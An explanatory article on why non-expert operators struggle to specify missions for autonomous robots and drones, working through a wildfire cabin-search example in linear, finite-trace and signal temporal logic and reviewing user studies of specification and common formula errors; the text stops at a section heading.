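# Specifying complex missions for autonomous systems: why non-expert operators find it hard and what formal languages contribute

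## Missions, operators and temporal logic

An autonomous system is a robot, vehicle or fleet that chooses its own actions to carry out a task. Its operator is the person who sets the task and is responsible for the result. A mission has several goals, an order or timetable, places to avoid and events to respond to, so it is more than a single command such as "go to the gate". To plan a mission, the system needs a specification, a statement of the mission precise enough to compute with.

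Many operators cannot write such a statement. Non-expert operators, such as farmers, warehouse supervisors or rescue volunteers, may know their work thoroughly but have no training in robotics, programming or formal logic. Researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) in Massachusetts say this motivates their work, because most end users still find it difficult to state their goals in the many planning formalisms that exist. The US military faces the same problem on a larger scale and has looked for ways to command fleets in plain language. Plain language is easy for operators but leaves gaps, which a human listener fills without noticing. Temporal logic, a family of formal languages for stating when things must hold, closes those gaps, but someone must then decide the details that plain language left out.

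### Three cabins and a formula

Suppose that a volunteer, searching the hills after a wildfire, tells a drone: "Check cabins A, B and C and come back. Stay out of the burn area. If you see a person, report it." A second volunteer would know what to do. For the drone, the translation starts with propositions, basic statements that are either true or false at each moment:

- a, b, c: the drone is at cabin A, at cabin B, at cabin C
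- h: the drone is at home
- n: the drone is in the burn area
- p: the drone sees a person
- r: the drone sends a report

The translation has already lost part of the instruction, because "check" has become "be at" and a does not require the drone to point its camera at the door. Someone also has to link a to coordinates, n to an outline on a map, and p to the output of a detector that makes mistakes. This step, called grounding, is not part of the logic.

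A trace is the record of one run, step by step, with the propositions that are true at each step. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes traces. It takes the ordinary "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→) and adds four operators:

- G x, "always": x holds now and at every later step.
- F x, "eventually": x holds now or at some later step.
- X x, "next": x holds at the next step.
- x U y, "until": y holds now or at some later step, and x holds at every step before that.

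Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in their survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, take "next" and "until" as basic and define the other two operators from them. A trace satisfies x U y at step i if y holds at some step j ≥ i and x holds at every step k with i ≤ k < j. F x is then shorthand for "true U x", and G x for ¬F ¬x, meaning that x never fails.

With these the volunteer's order becomes the formula M:

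M = F(a ∧ F h) ∧ F(b ∧ F h) ∧ F(c ∧ F h) ∧ G ¬n ∧ G(p → F r)

The first clause requires the drone to be at cabin A at some point, and to be home then or later. The next two do the same for B and C. G ¬n keeps the drone out of the burn area at every step, and the last clause requires a report to follow any sighting. A beginner might well leave out the nesting in the first three clauses and write F a ∧ F b ∧ F c ∧ F h, but "eventually" includes the present, so a drone that is at home before take-off already satisfies F h and need not return.

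### What the formula lets through

We can find out what M means by trying it on flights. Each trace below is a whole flight, counted from the first stop after take-off, and the drone never enters the burn area in any of them.

| Flight | Satisfies M? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, h | yes | a return home follows each cabin |
| a, b, h, c | no | no return follows cabin C |
| a, h, b, h, c, h | yes | a return home follows each cabin |
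| a, b, c, h, a | yes | the return at the fourth step is enough |
| a with p, b, c, h with r | yes | the report comes, three stops after the sighting |

The first three clauses of M together require that at some moment the drone is at home and has already been to all three cabins. These clauses don't restrict how many times it goes home before then or what it does afterwards. The third flight therefore passes, though a volunteer who pictured one round trip may not want the drone to keep returning home along the way, or may not mind if the battery is small. The instruction "Check cabins A, B and C and come back" doesn't specify whether these extra returns are acceptable.

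In the fourth flight, the drone completes its round, comes home and leaves again for cabin A. This flight also satisfies M. The clause G(h → G h) means that once the drone is home, it stays home. Adding it to M rules out both the commuting flight and the second departure. It also rules out a stop at home to recharge, and if the trace starts before take-off, it prohibits the drone from leaving at all.

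F r requires a report but sets no deadline, so the drone can see an injured person at cabin A and send word when it lands. One report at the end also covers any number of sightings. Replacing F with "next" gives G(p → X r), which requires a report at the very next step, but how soon that is depends on how steps are defined. Tumova and colleagues list several conventions in use. A new step may begin whenever some proposition changes, whenever the robot crosses into a new cell of its map, or at fixed intervals of time. Under the first convention, a drone that hovers over a person for ten minutes before reporting has still reported at the next step.

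### Flights that end, and distances in metres

Standard LTL describes traces that never end, so it suits a server or a patrol robot better than a battery-powered drone. Its finite version, LTLf, uses the same symbols but evaluates formulas over traces that end. *Sampling-based path planning under temporal logic constraints with real-time adaptation* (2023) uses LTLf because it is expressive enough for robots with a limited power supply. *Resource-Constrained Robotic Planning in the face of Mixed Uncertainty* (2026) also plans from LTLf formulas, over runs of finite but unbounded length.

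Some formulas are much shorter over finite traces. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), Greenman, Prasad and colleagues give the example of a philosopher who must eat her ice cream before it melts if she wants it. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, G(w → F e) is enough, where w means she wants it and e means she eats it. Over infinite traces, the same requirement needs an additional proposition for "melted" and four clauses. The cabin mission benefits in the same way, because in LTLf the report has to come before the flight ends.

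Other formulas are written the same way on finite traces but change their meaning. Over infinite traces, GF a makes the drone revisit cabin A forever, and FG h means that from some point on it always stays home. In 2013 De Giacomo and Vardi pointed out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that on a finite trace both patterns constrain only the last step. GF a then requires only that the drone finish at cabin A, and FG h only that it finish at home, even if it comes back and goes out again before then. The request-and-response clause G(p → F r) keeps its meaning. The "next" formula X r is false at the last step in LTLf, whatever r is, because no next step exists. A drone under G(p → X r) that sees someone in the final step therefore violates its specification whatever it does.

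Neither version can express seconds or metres. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Ničković, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which can express both. Its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and its operators carry time intervals. The formula G(p → F[0,30] r) gives the volunteer's report a deadline, requiring it within thirty seconds of any sighting. In later work, Maler and Ničković give an example of the kind of requirement engineers had in mind: the absolute value of a signal must always stay below 6, and whenever a trigger rises, that value must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

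Because STL works with numbers, it can also measure how well a flight satisfies a formula. This measure is called robustness, and in its simplest form it is a margin. For a single threshold, the margin is the distance to that threshold. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the flight, "eventually" takes the largest, "and" takes the smaller of two, and "not" flips the sign. For example, if a drone must always stay at least 50 m from the fire and its measured distances are 80, 62 and 55 m, the margins are 30, 12 and 5 m, so the flight has a margin of 5 m. If the drone had once come as close as 47 m, the flight's margin would have been −3 m, a violation by 3 m.

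The number is useful but a little crude. A flight that dips to 55 m once scores the same as one that spends an hour there. Because "and" compares margins directly, a formula about both fire and battery treats five metres and five per cent of charge as equal unless someone rescales them first. STL is also harder to compute with. Tumova and colleagues note that checking a system and generating its behaviour are generally decidable for LTL, meaning that an algorithm exists which always finishes with the right answer, but generally not for STL. Planners for STL therefore tend to treat the problem as optimisation and search for the trajectory with the largest margin.

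### Synthesis, verification and monitoring

A specification has three uses, and an operator may need all of them on the same day.

The first is synthesis, which means computing a plan or controller from the formula. For LTLf, the usual method turns the formula into a finite automaton, a machine that reads the trace and stores only the information still needed to evaluate the formula. The automaton for M needs nineteen states. It tracks nine stages of progress (seven for the possible sets of cabins still to visit, one for "all visited, not yet home", and one for "done"). Each stage has two states, one with a report outstanding and one without. The remaining state records that the drone has entered the burn area and the mission has failed. The planner then pairs every state with every cell of the map, which gives 760 pairs on a map of 40 cells. A plan is a path through these pairs that ends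 in "done, no report outstanding". For endless traces, the planner searches for a path that leads into a loop. In the worst case, the automaton grows exponentially with the length of the formula, though Tumova and colleagues say that it is usually much smaller in practice.

The drone chooses where to fly but not whether a person appears (p), so the planner has to treat the surroundings as an opponent in a game and find a strategy that works against every move. The result has to include what to do if someone turns up at cabin B, not just a route.

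Verification checks whether everything an existing controller can do satisfies the formula. A program called a model checker negates the formula and searches for a run of the system that satisfies the negation. If no such run exists, the system meets its specification; otherwise, the engineer gets the run as a counterexample, such as the flight a, b, h, c. The proof is about a model of the drone, so it applies to the real drone only to the extent that the model is accurate.

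Monitoring, the third use, checks a single run as it happens. The form of the formula determines what a monitor can conclude and when. If the drone crosses into the burn area, it violates G ¬n immediately. After a, b, h, c, no verdict is possible yet, because the drone may still come home. On an infinite trace, a monitor can never establish that the plain G(p → F r) has been violated, because the report may still come later. LTLf allows a verdict at landing, and the thirty-second version allows one after thirty seconds. Monitors of this general type have been used outside the laboratory. Rozier's *Specification* (2016) describes one that her group built to track the health of unmanned aircraft such as NASA's Swift and DragonEye.

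All three take the formula as given. Verification checks whether a system satisfies its specification, but it gives no evidence that the specification is what the operator meant, which is a matter of validation. Greenman and colleagues warn that synthesis from a well-formed but wrong formula produces a system that behaves as specified, whether or not that behavior is wanted. Their surveys found such mistakes even among experts. The 2026 survey by Tumova and colleagues contains one. In its running example, a robot must avoid an epoxy floor, but the printed formula contains ¬G epoxy where G ¬epoxy is meant. The printed version only requires the robot to be off the epoxy at some point. With the same mistake in M, the drone could fly through the fire as long as it was outside the fire at some point, and a model checker would accept the flight.

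### From tense logic to robots

Temporal logic began with the philosopher Arthur Prior, who was interested in free will and foreknowledge and developed a logic of tenses in the 1950s (Vardi, 2008). Pnueli brought it into computer science with *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). Until then, a program counted as correct if it stopped with the right output. Pnueli was interested in programs such as operating systems, which are meant to keep running and are correct if they respond properly to their inputs. He used only the operators "always" and "eventually"; "next" and "until" were added later.

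The last clause of M comes directly from that paper, where G(p → F q) expresses that every request eventually gets its response. As in the paper, the clause sets no limit on how long the response can take. Pnueli raised the question of whether it comes within microseconds or within ten seconds, and set it aside. He also remarked that his framework covered programs that drive robots, but he used only ordinary software in his examples.

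Model checking followed in 1981 and 1982, and by the mid-1990s practical tools accepted LTL. Chip makers were early customers. In his 2025 lecture *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*, Vardi recalls discussions at Intel in 1997. The engineers there found LTL too weak for their needs but turned down the stronger logics he offered because users would object. As hardware designers, these engineers were much more familiar with formal logic than a rescue volunteer is.

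Model checkers, which look for violations of a specification, can also produce robot plans. If a model checker is given the claim that no run fulfils the mission, any counterexample it finds is a run that does. *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Mobile Robots* (Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas, 2005) used model checkers to generate discrete plans, then converted them into continuous motion guaranteed to satisfy the same formula. *Where's Waldo?* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2007) added sensors so that the robot could react to what it found on the way. A fuller account, *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009), generates controllers automatically for tasks that include search and rescue, coverage and collision avoidance. It uses a restricted part of LTL to keep the computation manageable. The cabin mission, including its sightings,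 is the kind of task this work was meant to handle.

Since then the methods have multiplied. The survey by Tumova and colleagues covers planners that sample random motions, planners that optimise trajectories against STL margins, and controllers with a mathematical certificate of safety. In their judgement, three real-world problems hold the field back: uncertain surroundings, models that do not match the robot, and computations that grow too fast, above all for teams of robots. The survey has two paragraphs on how people produce the formulas. One covers writing them, directly or through structured English, graphical editors and language models, and the other covers learning them from examples.

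Specification may be the most time-consuming part of formal verification. Rozier reports that for one analysis, of a coordination protocol for automated air traffic control, preparing the inputs took over 100 person-hours, while the model checker ran for less than 10 hours. A follow-up study of a more complex version needed over 1,000 person-hours to produce the inputs for 1,620 checks, which averaged about five minutes each, or some 135 hours of computing. The inputs included models of the system as well as formulas, so these figures do not separate out the time spent on specification. They also come from one line of work on aviation and predate the language models that now draft formulas on request. But the people who spent those hours were specialists. Rozier expects that synthesis could eventually take over the half of the work that goes into building the model, though it would still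 need a formula to start from.

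## Finding out what the operator wants

Someone has to find out what the operator wants before writing a formula, and the operator's first instruction rarely includes enough information. People also ask for steps they don't need and misjudge what their own rules will do. Formal notation doesn't help establish what they want. The formula M for the cabin mission is precise, but it describes only one of several missions the volunteer may have had in mind.

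### Sixteen readings of one instruction

Suppose we ask just four questions, each with two possible answers, about the volunteer's instruction for the cabin mission. Traces again start at the first stop after take-off and end with the flight. A new proposition, m, means that the drone is in the burn area or within 50 m of it.

| Question | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the order of the cabins matter? | No: F a ∧ F b ∧ F c | Yes, A, then B, then C: (¬b U a) ∧ (¬c U b) ∧ F c |
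| When does the drone come home? | Once, at the end: F h ∧ G(h → G h) | After each cabin: G(a → ((¬b ∧ ¬c) U h)), and likewise for b and c |
| How soon must it report? | By the end of the flight: G(p → F r) | At the next step: G(p → X r) |
| How near the burn area may it fly? | Up to the edge: G ¬n | No nearer than 50 m: G ¬m |

Any answer to one question can go with any answer to the others, so the instruction has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 readings. Taking the first answer in every row gives

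R1 = F a ∧ F b ∧ F c ∧ F h ∧ G(h → G h) ∧ G(p → F r) ∧ G ¬n

and taking the second answer in every row gives

R16 = (¬b U a) ∧ (¬c U b) ∧ F c ∧ G(a → ((¬b ∧ ¬c) U h)) ∧ G(b → ((¬a ∧ ¬c) U h)) ∧ G(c → ((¬a ∧ ¬b) U h)) ∧ G(p → X r) ∧ G ¬m

The "until" clauses at the start of R16 keep the drone away from B until it has been to A, and away from C until it has been to B. A more obvious formula, F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F c)), would not enforce this order, because the drone could visit C first and then visit A, B and C in turn. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) describe the same problem in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, with a robot that must visit a kitchen and then an office.

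If the drone sees nobody and stays well clear of the fire, the flight a, b, c, h satisfies R1 but violates R16, while a, h, b, h, c, h satisfies R16 but violates R1. No flight satisfies both, because R1 keeps the drone at home once it gets there and R16 sends it out again. Someone therefore has to ask the volunteer about coming home. A planner that doesn't know the answers to the other three questions could take the stricter answer to each and be right either way. A drone that visits the cabins in order has also visited them, one that reports at once has also reported by the end, and one that stays 50 m from the burn area has also stayed out of it.

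The stricter answer has drawbacks, though. A fixed order may lengthen the flight, and if cabin C stands 30 m from burnt ground, the 50 m margin makes the mission impossible.

Sixteen readings is also an undercount. The instruction doesn't specify whether a firefighter counts as a person, or whether the drone should stay with anyone it finds or carry on to the next cabin. Each further yes-or-no question doubles the number of readings, so these two bring it to 64.

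Robotics practitioners also write mission descriptions with this kind of ambiguity. Menghi and colleagues collected 441 descriptions, nearly all from development tools that practitioners use, and found most of them ambiguous.

### What people leave out

Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, measured how much people leave unsaid. Fifty college students with no robotics experience watched videos of a robot doing 15 tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl or sorting objects by colour. For each task, they wrote how they would ask another person to do it. Xu and Wu then split each task into single manipulations, each with an action, an object and a destination, and checked the 750 instructions against them.

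The students' instructions were only slightly longer for longer tasks, averaging 9.1 words for a single manipulation and 15.8 for three or more. The share of actions, objects and destinations that they mentioned in any form fell from 0.95 to 0.74. The share they named directly, so that the listener would not have to look around to understand them, fell from 0.89 to 0.27. The students always described the manipulation when there was only one, but for the longest tasks they described about one separate manipulation for every five the robot had to perform.

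This is sensible behaviour towards a human listener. When a rule ("put all the black objects in the bin") or a purpose (such as clearing a table) covered the whole task, the students tended to give that, and they listed individual steps mainly when nothing shorter would do. Xu and Wu deliberately had them address a person, because people may speak more literally to a robot. The figures therefore describe a habit that operators bring from talking to people, and a volunteer typing to a drone might be more explicit.

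Some omissions reduce success much more than others. Xu and Wu tested three models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, on 120 simulated tasks. The best model succeeded 38% of the time when the instruction stated everything. Success fell by only 2.8 percentage points when the instruction described an object by its place in the scene instead of naming it. It fell by 11.1 points when the instruction left out the objects and destinations, and by 15.2 when it gave only the purpose. An interface that can ask only a few questions should probably not use them to find out which mug the operator means.

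Some omissions concern the surroundings rather than the task. The volunteer may assume that the drone will have a radio signal at cabin B, or that the fire has not reached cabin C since someone drew the map. *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (2017) describes a robot that uses synthesis to find what must be true of its surroundings for the task to succeed. The robot then asks the user to confirm or reject each assumption, phrased as a question about objects in the scene, so users don't need to know what the robot can and cannot do. But synthesis can only find assumptions about things in its model. If the model has no proposition for radio signal, the robot will never ask about the signal at cabin B.

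### What people add

People tend to give too many steps when asked to list them. Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, recruited 61 people online to instruct a hospital robot. About half chose their own task. The others received two goals in no particular order: the patient must have ibuprofen, and the intensive-care doctor must have an X-ray file. Everyone first described the task in their own words and then built a list of steps from a menu. The software removed every step that the robot's planner could fill in. For example, an order to deliver ibuprofen to the doctor implies fetching the ibuprofen and finding the doctor. Participants could then put steps back or remove more.

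Among the 21 people with set goals whose lists achieved both goals, the average list shrank from 9.5 steps to 4.5, and to 3.9 after participants made their own corrections. The surplus steps led to unnecessary actions when the hospital changed. A robot told to go to room 1201 and hand over the medicine goes there even if it passes the patient in the corridor. When Li and Porfirio moved the objects around, the robot needed an average of 25.1 actions to carry out the original lists and 17.8 for the final versions, in which participants had also marked the steps where only the result mattered.

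Users may easily lose the habit of listing steps when they only need to state a goal. *iRoPro (2021)* tested a robot programming tool in which users state a goal and a planner finds the steps. In an early task, 6 of 20 users tried to add intermediate steps. A few tasks later, all 20 could use the tool with little or no help, and the main tasks took them 41 minutes on average. One further user, whom the analysis excluded, never grasped the concepts.

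Operators include some extra steps for a reason, however. In Li and Porfirio's study, 40% of the people who chose their own task restored at least one step that the software had removed. One participant with set goals, who expected a robot to make more mistakes than people do, explained that "the procedure is more important than the end result for me". Another put the patient's medicine before the doctor's file, although the goals had no order. An interface that shortens the operator's list without showing the result would have lost both preferences.

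An interface also can't simply infer the order of steps from the operator's wording. Of the participants with the two unordered goals, 77% used words such as "then" or "after" in their descriptions, compared with 23% of those who chose their own task. At the end, participants sorted their steps into groups that the robot could do in any order. Of the 22 participants who chose their own task and had used words that hint at an order or the lack of one, only 13 made any grouping that matched their wording, even though one match anywhere was enough.

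### Rules with side effects

Operators who set rules for a robot may not see how those rules affect its routes. Blidaru, Smith and Kulić (2018), in *Assessing user specifications for robot task planning*, asked eight university students to act as managers of a warehouse robot. Each student saw the same map, with a busy lobby in the middle, storage areas, a laboratory closed to robots and two hallways reserved for machines. They had to make sure the robot could safely reach any of three destinations from any of three starting points, and could draw any number of no-go zones and one-way or two-way roads to do so.

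The software treated the map as a grid of points joined by links. A no-go zone deleted every link that touched it. A one-way road deleted the links against the traffic, halved the cost of travelling along the road and doubled the cost of leaving it. Blidaru and colleagues then calculated three measures on the grid:

- Entropy measures how many choices the robot has at each point. Each exit gets a probability p in proportion to 1 divided by its cost, and the entropy of the point is −Σ p log₂ p. Four equally cheap exits give 2 bits. On a one-way road the probabilities are 2/3 for going on and 1/6 for each side, which gives about 1.25 bits. The total over the map is lower when the robot is more predictable.
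- Path coverage counts the points that lie on at least one shortest route between an assigned start and destination. A low count means that staff will meet the robot in fewer places.
- Loss of efficiency is (dₛ − d_b) / d_b, where dₛ is the length of the shortest route under the rules and d_b its length without them. If the rules turn a 100 m trip into 117 m, the loss is 17%.

The students drew 23 marks each on average, covering 53% of the map, and their layouts differed widely. One layout made the task impossible because it left the robot no permitted route from the third starting point to the third destination. The student did not notice the fault, which is hard to see on the map. At the end of the study, each student steered the robot along one of the nine routes, which could not reveal a fault in the other eight.

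The other seven specifications lengthened the assigned routes by about 17% on average. Three of them added less than 10% but had higher path coverage than the rest, so their routes were shorter but less predictable. These three students rated how well they had specified the task at 7.3 out of 10 on average. The four students whose rules lengthened the routes most gave themselves 8.8, and the student whose task was impossible gave a rating slightly below 7.3.

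Blidaru and colleagues conclude that the students could not judge their own work. The ratings are weak evidence for this because they compare only three people with four. The students had not seen the measures, and their instructions asked for safe arrival but did not mention short routes. A student who tightly restricted the robot's movement may have been rating the control this gave. The impossible task is stronger evidence because it failed to achieve safe arrival, which the instructions did ask for.

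The study also reports losses between every pair of points on the map, which were 430% for the best specification and averaged about 4,700% for the rest. These figures are high partly because the scoring sets the distance between two points to the number of points in the grid when no route exists. On a grid of 1,000 points, two neighbouring points with no permitted route between them would count as 1,000 steps apart instead of one, a loss of 99,900%. Every point inside a no-go zone is unreachable, so a student who correctly closed off the laboratory got a worse score. Some layouts did block traffic between large parts of the map, but the average doesn't mean that typical trips became 48 times as long.

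Blidaru (2019), in *Assessing user specifications of robot behaviour for material transport tasks*, presents both the first study and a larger one that followed. Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) describe the larger study in detail in *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*. They asked 31 people, most of them from an engineering faculty, to set traffic rules for a simulated factory based on a real one. Each participant drew between 10 and 38 rules. The system then showed them up to 20 pairs of routes, with each route's travel time and the rules it broke, and learned from their choices how much each rule mattered to them.

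All but one of the 31 participants preferred a route that departed from their original specification at least once, and on average they chose the alternative in 44% of the rounds. The assigned trips took 1.81 times as long under the original rules as with no rules, and 1.55 times as long after the participants' choices. Part of this gain comes from the design, because the system could only relax rules, never tighten them. The robot also became slightly less predictable. The choices are more informative than the gain, because they show that many participants had apparently drawn as fixed rules what they meant as preferences, and would give them up for a faster trip.

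Seeing the consequences changed how people judged their specifications. After the rounds of choices, participants with many rules rated their specifications lower than those with few, and almost half of all participants wanted to go back and change their rules. Ten of the 31 had used the system once before, and their first attempts varied less than the others' in how much they slowed the robot. This suggests that people learn something from even one session, although the study did not assign people to the two groups at random.

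### What to ask, and signs of a gap

An interviewer, or an interface doing the same job, should first ask what the mission is for. If the volunteer wants to know whether anyone is sheltering in the cabins, the drone needs a view inside, so the proposition a needs changing. The interviewer should then ask, about each step, the question Li and Porfirio put to their participants: does the robot have to do exactly this, or does only the result matter? Whatever words the operator used, the interviewer should also ask separately about order. For each event, the operator has to decide what counts as the event, how soon the drone must respond and what happens to the rest of the mission.

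Wilde and colleagues give each prohibition a weight, the amount of time saved that would justify breaking it. They infer the weights from users' choices because few people could state them. An interviewer can learn some of this by asking why the rule exists. If the burn area is off limits because heat damages the drone, a margin around it makes sense and no time saved justifies crossing it. If the volunteer only meant that nobody needs to search there, a short cut over its edge may be fine.

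Showing the operator a result early also helps. Porfirio and Roberts (2024), in *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots*, built a tool in which users state goals, a planner fills in the steps and a display shows the finished plan before the robot moves. Their results suggest that the display helped people write better programs. For the cabin mission, showing the operator two sketches on a map, one with a single round trip and one with three, would settle the question about coming home faster than discussing the word "back".

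Several signs suggest that a specification is still missing something. One short phrase may cover many actions, as "check the cabins" does. A verb in the instruction may have no matching proposition, or an event may have no deadline. An operator who puts back a step the planner considers redundant probably has a reason and should be asked for it. A long list of rules is also a warning, since first-time users in the study by Wilde and colleagues gave up more of their original routes the more rules they had drawn. From the map alone, software can also detect when no permitted route connects a start and destination, or when a permitted route is far longer than the same trip without the rules.

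## Writing a mission in temporal logic and the mistakes people make

Once the operator has decided what the mission is, someone has to write it as a formula, and even specialists often get it wrong. Two researchers noticed this at a talk on robot planning, where the speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience caught. They and two colleagues then ran the first study of how people misunderstand LTL (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022).

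### Reading, writing and matching

The study used three tasks. In one, people described a formula in English. In another, they wrote a formula for an English sentence. In the third, they saw a formula and a trace and decided whether the trace satisfied the formula. The researchers ran four rounds over two years:

- In 2020, 90 students on an applied logic course at a US university answered translation questions and made up new ones. Software favoured the questions that drew the most disagreement, which helped to uncover difficulties that experts might not think of.
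- In 2021, 57 students on the same course answered 19 questions about a panel with red, green and blue lights. This round added the trace questions.
- Later that year, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, most of them in formal methods, answered nine questions each.
- In 2022, 11 students thought aloud while answering similar questions about a robotic locomotive.

Writing formulas was the hardest task. In the last three rounds, 47%, 28% and 47% of the written formulas were wrong, compared with 23%, 15% and 24% of the English descriptions. The two tasks used different questions, which may explain some of the gap. A few of the formulas marked wrong were reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. For example, some students took "Blue will turn on" to mean that the light must be off first. The 2021 class gave 18 answers of this kind, and without them its error rate would fall from 47%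 to about 41%.

In 2024 Greenman and colleagues added five datasets with more than 3,000 responses. The first three rows in the table cover groups who knew temporal logic and answered questions that contrasted LTL with LTLf. The last two rows cover students in a US embedded systems course who were new to temporal logic and answered questions about LTL only.

| Group | People | Wrong when matching traces | Wrong when describing | Wrong when writing |
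|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK students, 2023 | 22 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| UK students, 2024 | 18 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Specialists at a symposium on LTLf | 24 | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Newcomers, after reading a textbook | 31 | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Newcomers, after a lecture | 24 | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The order of difficulty is the same in every row, but Greenman and colleagues warn against comparing percentages between groups because the groups did not all get the same questions. The survey conditions also differed. The specialists had 15 minutes during a conference, and only ten finished in that time, while the UK students did the survey as homework shortly after a lecture on LTLf. The newcomers' second survey had more translation questions than their first, and harder ones, so they may have made some progress even though their error rates for writing were nearly equal in both.

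These error rates also depend heavily on who is learning and how. The UK students of 2023 had previously taken the LTL survey from the 2022 study and got 92% of it right. But they had chosen an advanced course on synthesis and planning, so they were probably more interested in logic than most.

### Always, eventually, until and next

Greenman and colleagues catalogued fourteen kinds of error in the wrong answers. Several could easily occur in the cabin mission.

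The most common error in writing formulas is leaving out "always" (G). The volunteer wants a report after any sighting, which is G(p → F r), but writes p → F r. Without the G, the formula only checks for a sighting at the first step. The flight a, b with p, c, h satisfies it because the drone sees nobody then, even though it later sees someone at cabin B and never reports it. Similarly, ¬n without the G only requires the drone to start outside the burn area. In the 2022 study, errors with "always" appeared in more than a third of the wrong formulas in each of the last three rounds.

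Asking a colleague to check the formula may not reveal a missing "always" (G), because readers tend to assume it is there. When Greenman and colleagues asked people to describe a formula of the form "if red, then red three steps later", several researchers and students described a rule that held at every step, even though the formula had no "always" in front. If the writer leaves out the G and the colleague assumes it, they will agree on what the formula means and both be wrong about what the drone does.

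Leaving out "eventually" makes a formula stricter and leaving out "always" makes it looser, unless the missing word belongs under a "not" or in the "if" part of a clause. If the volunteer writes G(p → r), for example, the drone must report in the same step as the sighting, so the flight a with p, b, c, h with r fails, although it satisfies M. Writing a ∧ b ∧ c for the three visits is worse, since it requires the drone to be at all three cabins in the first step. An operator is more likely to notice a formula that is too strict, because the planner may find no plan at all. If the formula is too loose, the planner returns a plan that seems fine.

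"Until" causes trouble because the English word has several meanings. Suppose the volunteer says "don't go to B until you've been to A" and writes ¬b U a. A drone that flies c, h obeys the sentence because it never goes to B, but it violates the formula because it never visits A. A planner will therefore send the drone to cabin A even if the volunteer only meant to forbid visiting B before A. The formula for the prohibition alone is (¬b U a) ∨ G ¬b, where ∨ means "or". Logicians call this "weak until". About half of the 2021 class and nine of the eleven students who thought aloud read "until" in the weak sense, as did two of the researchers. In formula R16 from the previous section, the "until" clauses have the stronger meaning and so require visits to A and B, which is why only C needs an F.

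People also expect the two sides of "until" never to overlap. Let o mean that the drone's rotors are on, and suppose the volunteer wants them to stay on until the drone is home. The formula o U h accepts a flight in which the rotors keep running after the drone gets home. To make them stop, the volunteer has to write o U (h ∧ ¬o). Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, in their 2026 talk *Eventually, Understanding*, use two sentences about a robot to show why this is confusing. If a robot won't leave its dock until its battery is full, it may stay there afterwards. If its motor is always on until it reaches its destination, we assume that the motor then stops. Both sentences use "until", and listeners work out the difference from what they know about docks and motors.

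Another mistake with "until" is to put an "always" on its left, as in G(red) U ¬red. The formula looks like "red stays on until it goes off", but G(red) requires red to stay on forever. The formula is therefore true exactly when the light is off at the first step, because the right-hand side then holds at once and the left-hand side never has to hold. Greenman and colleagues call the formula unsatisfiable, which is not quite right because this case satisfies it.

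People lose count of the steps when they use "next" (X). Some write "and" where they mean "and then". For a drone that starts at cabin A and flies straight to B, the right formula is a ∧ X b, whereas a ∧ b requires the drone to be in both places at once. Two students and two researchers made this mistake in the 2022 study, and more people made it with "if … then".

Newcomers sometimes think that a chain of "nexts" covers every step along the way. Asked to say that a red light cannot stay on for three states in a row, eleven of their answers took the form G ¬X X X red. Suppose the volunteer uses the same form to stop the drone from spending three steps in a row at cabin B:

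- Written: G ¬X X X b
- Meant: G ¬(b ∧ X b ∧ X X b)

The written formula forbids the drone from visiting B from the fourth step onwards but allows it to do so in the first three. It accepts the flight b, b, b, h, which the volunteer wanted to rule out, and rejects a, c, h, b, which should be allowed. The experienced groups did not make this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues think it may be easy to correct. The researchers had not thought to look for it, so surveys of experts may miss other difficulties that only beginners have.

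Using English words for the operators doesn't necessarily help. The class of 2021 wrote "after" for "next", and some students put it between two expressions, as they would in English, as in "Red after (not Red)". Their software treated the space before "after" as "and" without warning, so the formula was valid but didn't mean what they intended. The following year's course used "next_state" instead, and the maintainers of Alloy, the modelling language behind the software, agreed to stop treating such spaces as "and".

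### Exactly once

"The light turns on exactly once" looks like a simple requirement, but it catches experts as well as students. Suppose the volunteer wants the drone to visit cabin A exactly once, to save battery. A natural attempt is

F(a ∧ X G ¬a)

which requires the drone to be at A at some point and never again after that. The flight a, b, a, c, h satisfies this formula even though it visits A twice. "Eventually" can pick out any step, so it picks the second visit, and nothing in the formula restricts what happened earlier. The right formula also covers the time before the visit:

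¬a U (a ∧ X G ¬a)

Here the drone must stay away from A until it makes its last visit there. The flight a, b, a, c, h fails because the drone returns to A after its first visit, and it had already been to A before its second.

In the 2022 study, twelve students in the 2021 class made this error, as did three of the think-aloud participants and two formal-methods researchers. In 2024 it appeared in 24 answers from 14 people, including eight answers from the symposium specialists. Greenman and colleagues suggest that people want "eventually" to mean "the first time this happens". They found the same assumption in a published robotics paper and heard it in talks.

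Another answer to the exactly-once question was (¬red U red) ∧ F(red → X G ¬red). Greenman and colleagues explain that the two halves can refer to different flashes of the light. The second half is even weaker than that, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false. Any step with the light off satisfies red → X G ¬red, so the second half only rules out a light that is on at every step.

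The right formula also needs a change to work for a flight that ends. Suppose the volunteer wants the drone to come home exactly once and writes ¬h U (h ∧ X G ¬h). The flight a, b, c, h does this, but the formula rejects it because in LTLf, X is always false at the last step. Replacing X with LTLf's "weak next" operator, which constrains the next step only if there is one, makes the formula accept the flight. In the 2024 data, 31 answers required too many or too few steps, an error that mixing up these two operators can cause.

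### A tutor built from wrong answers

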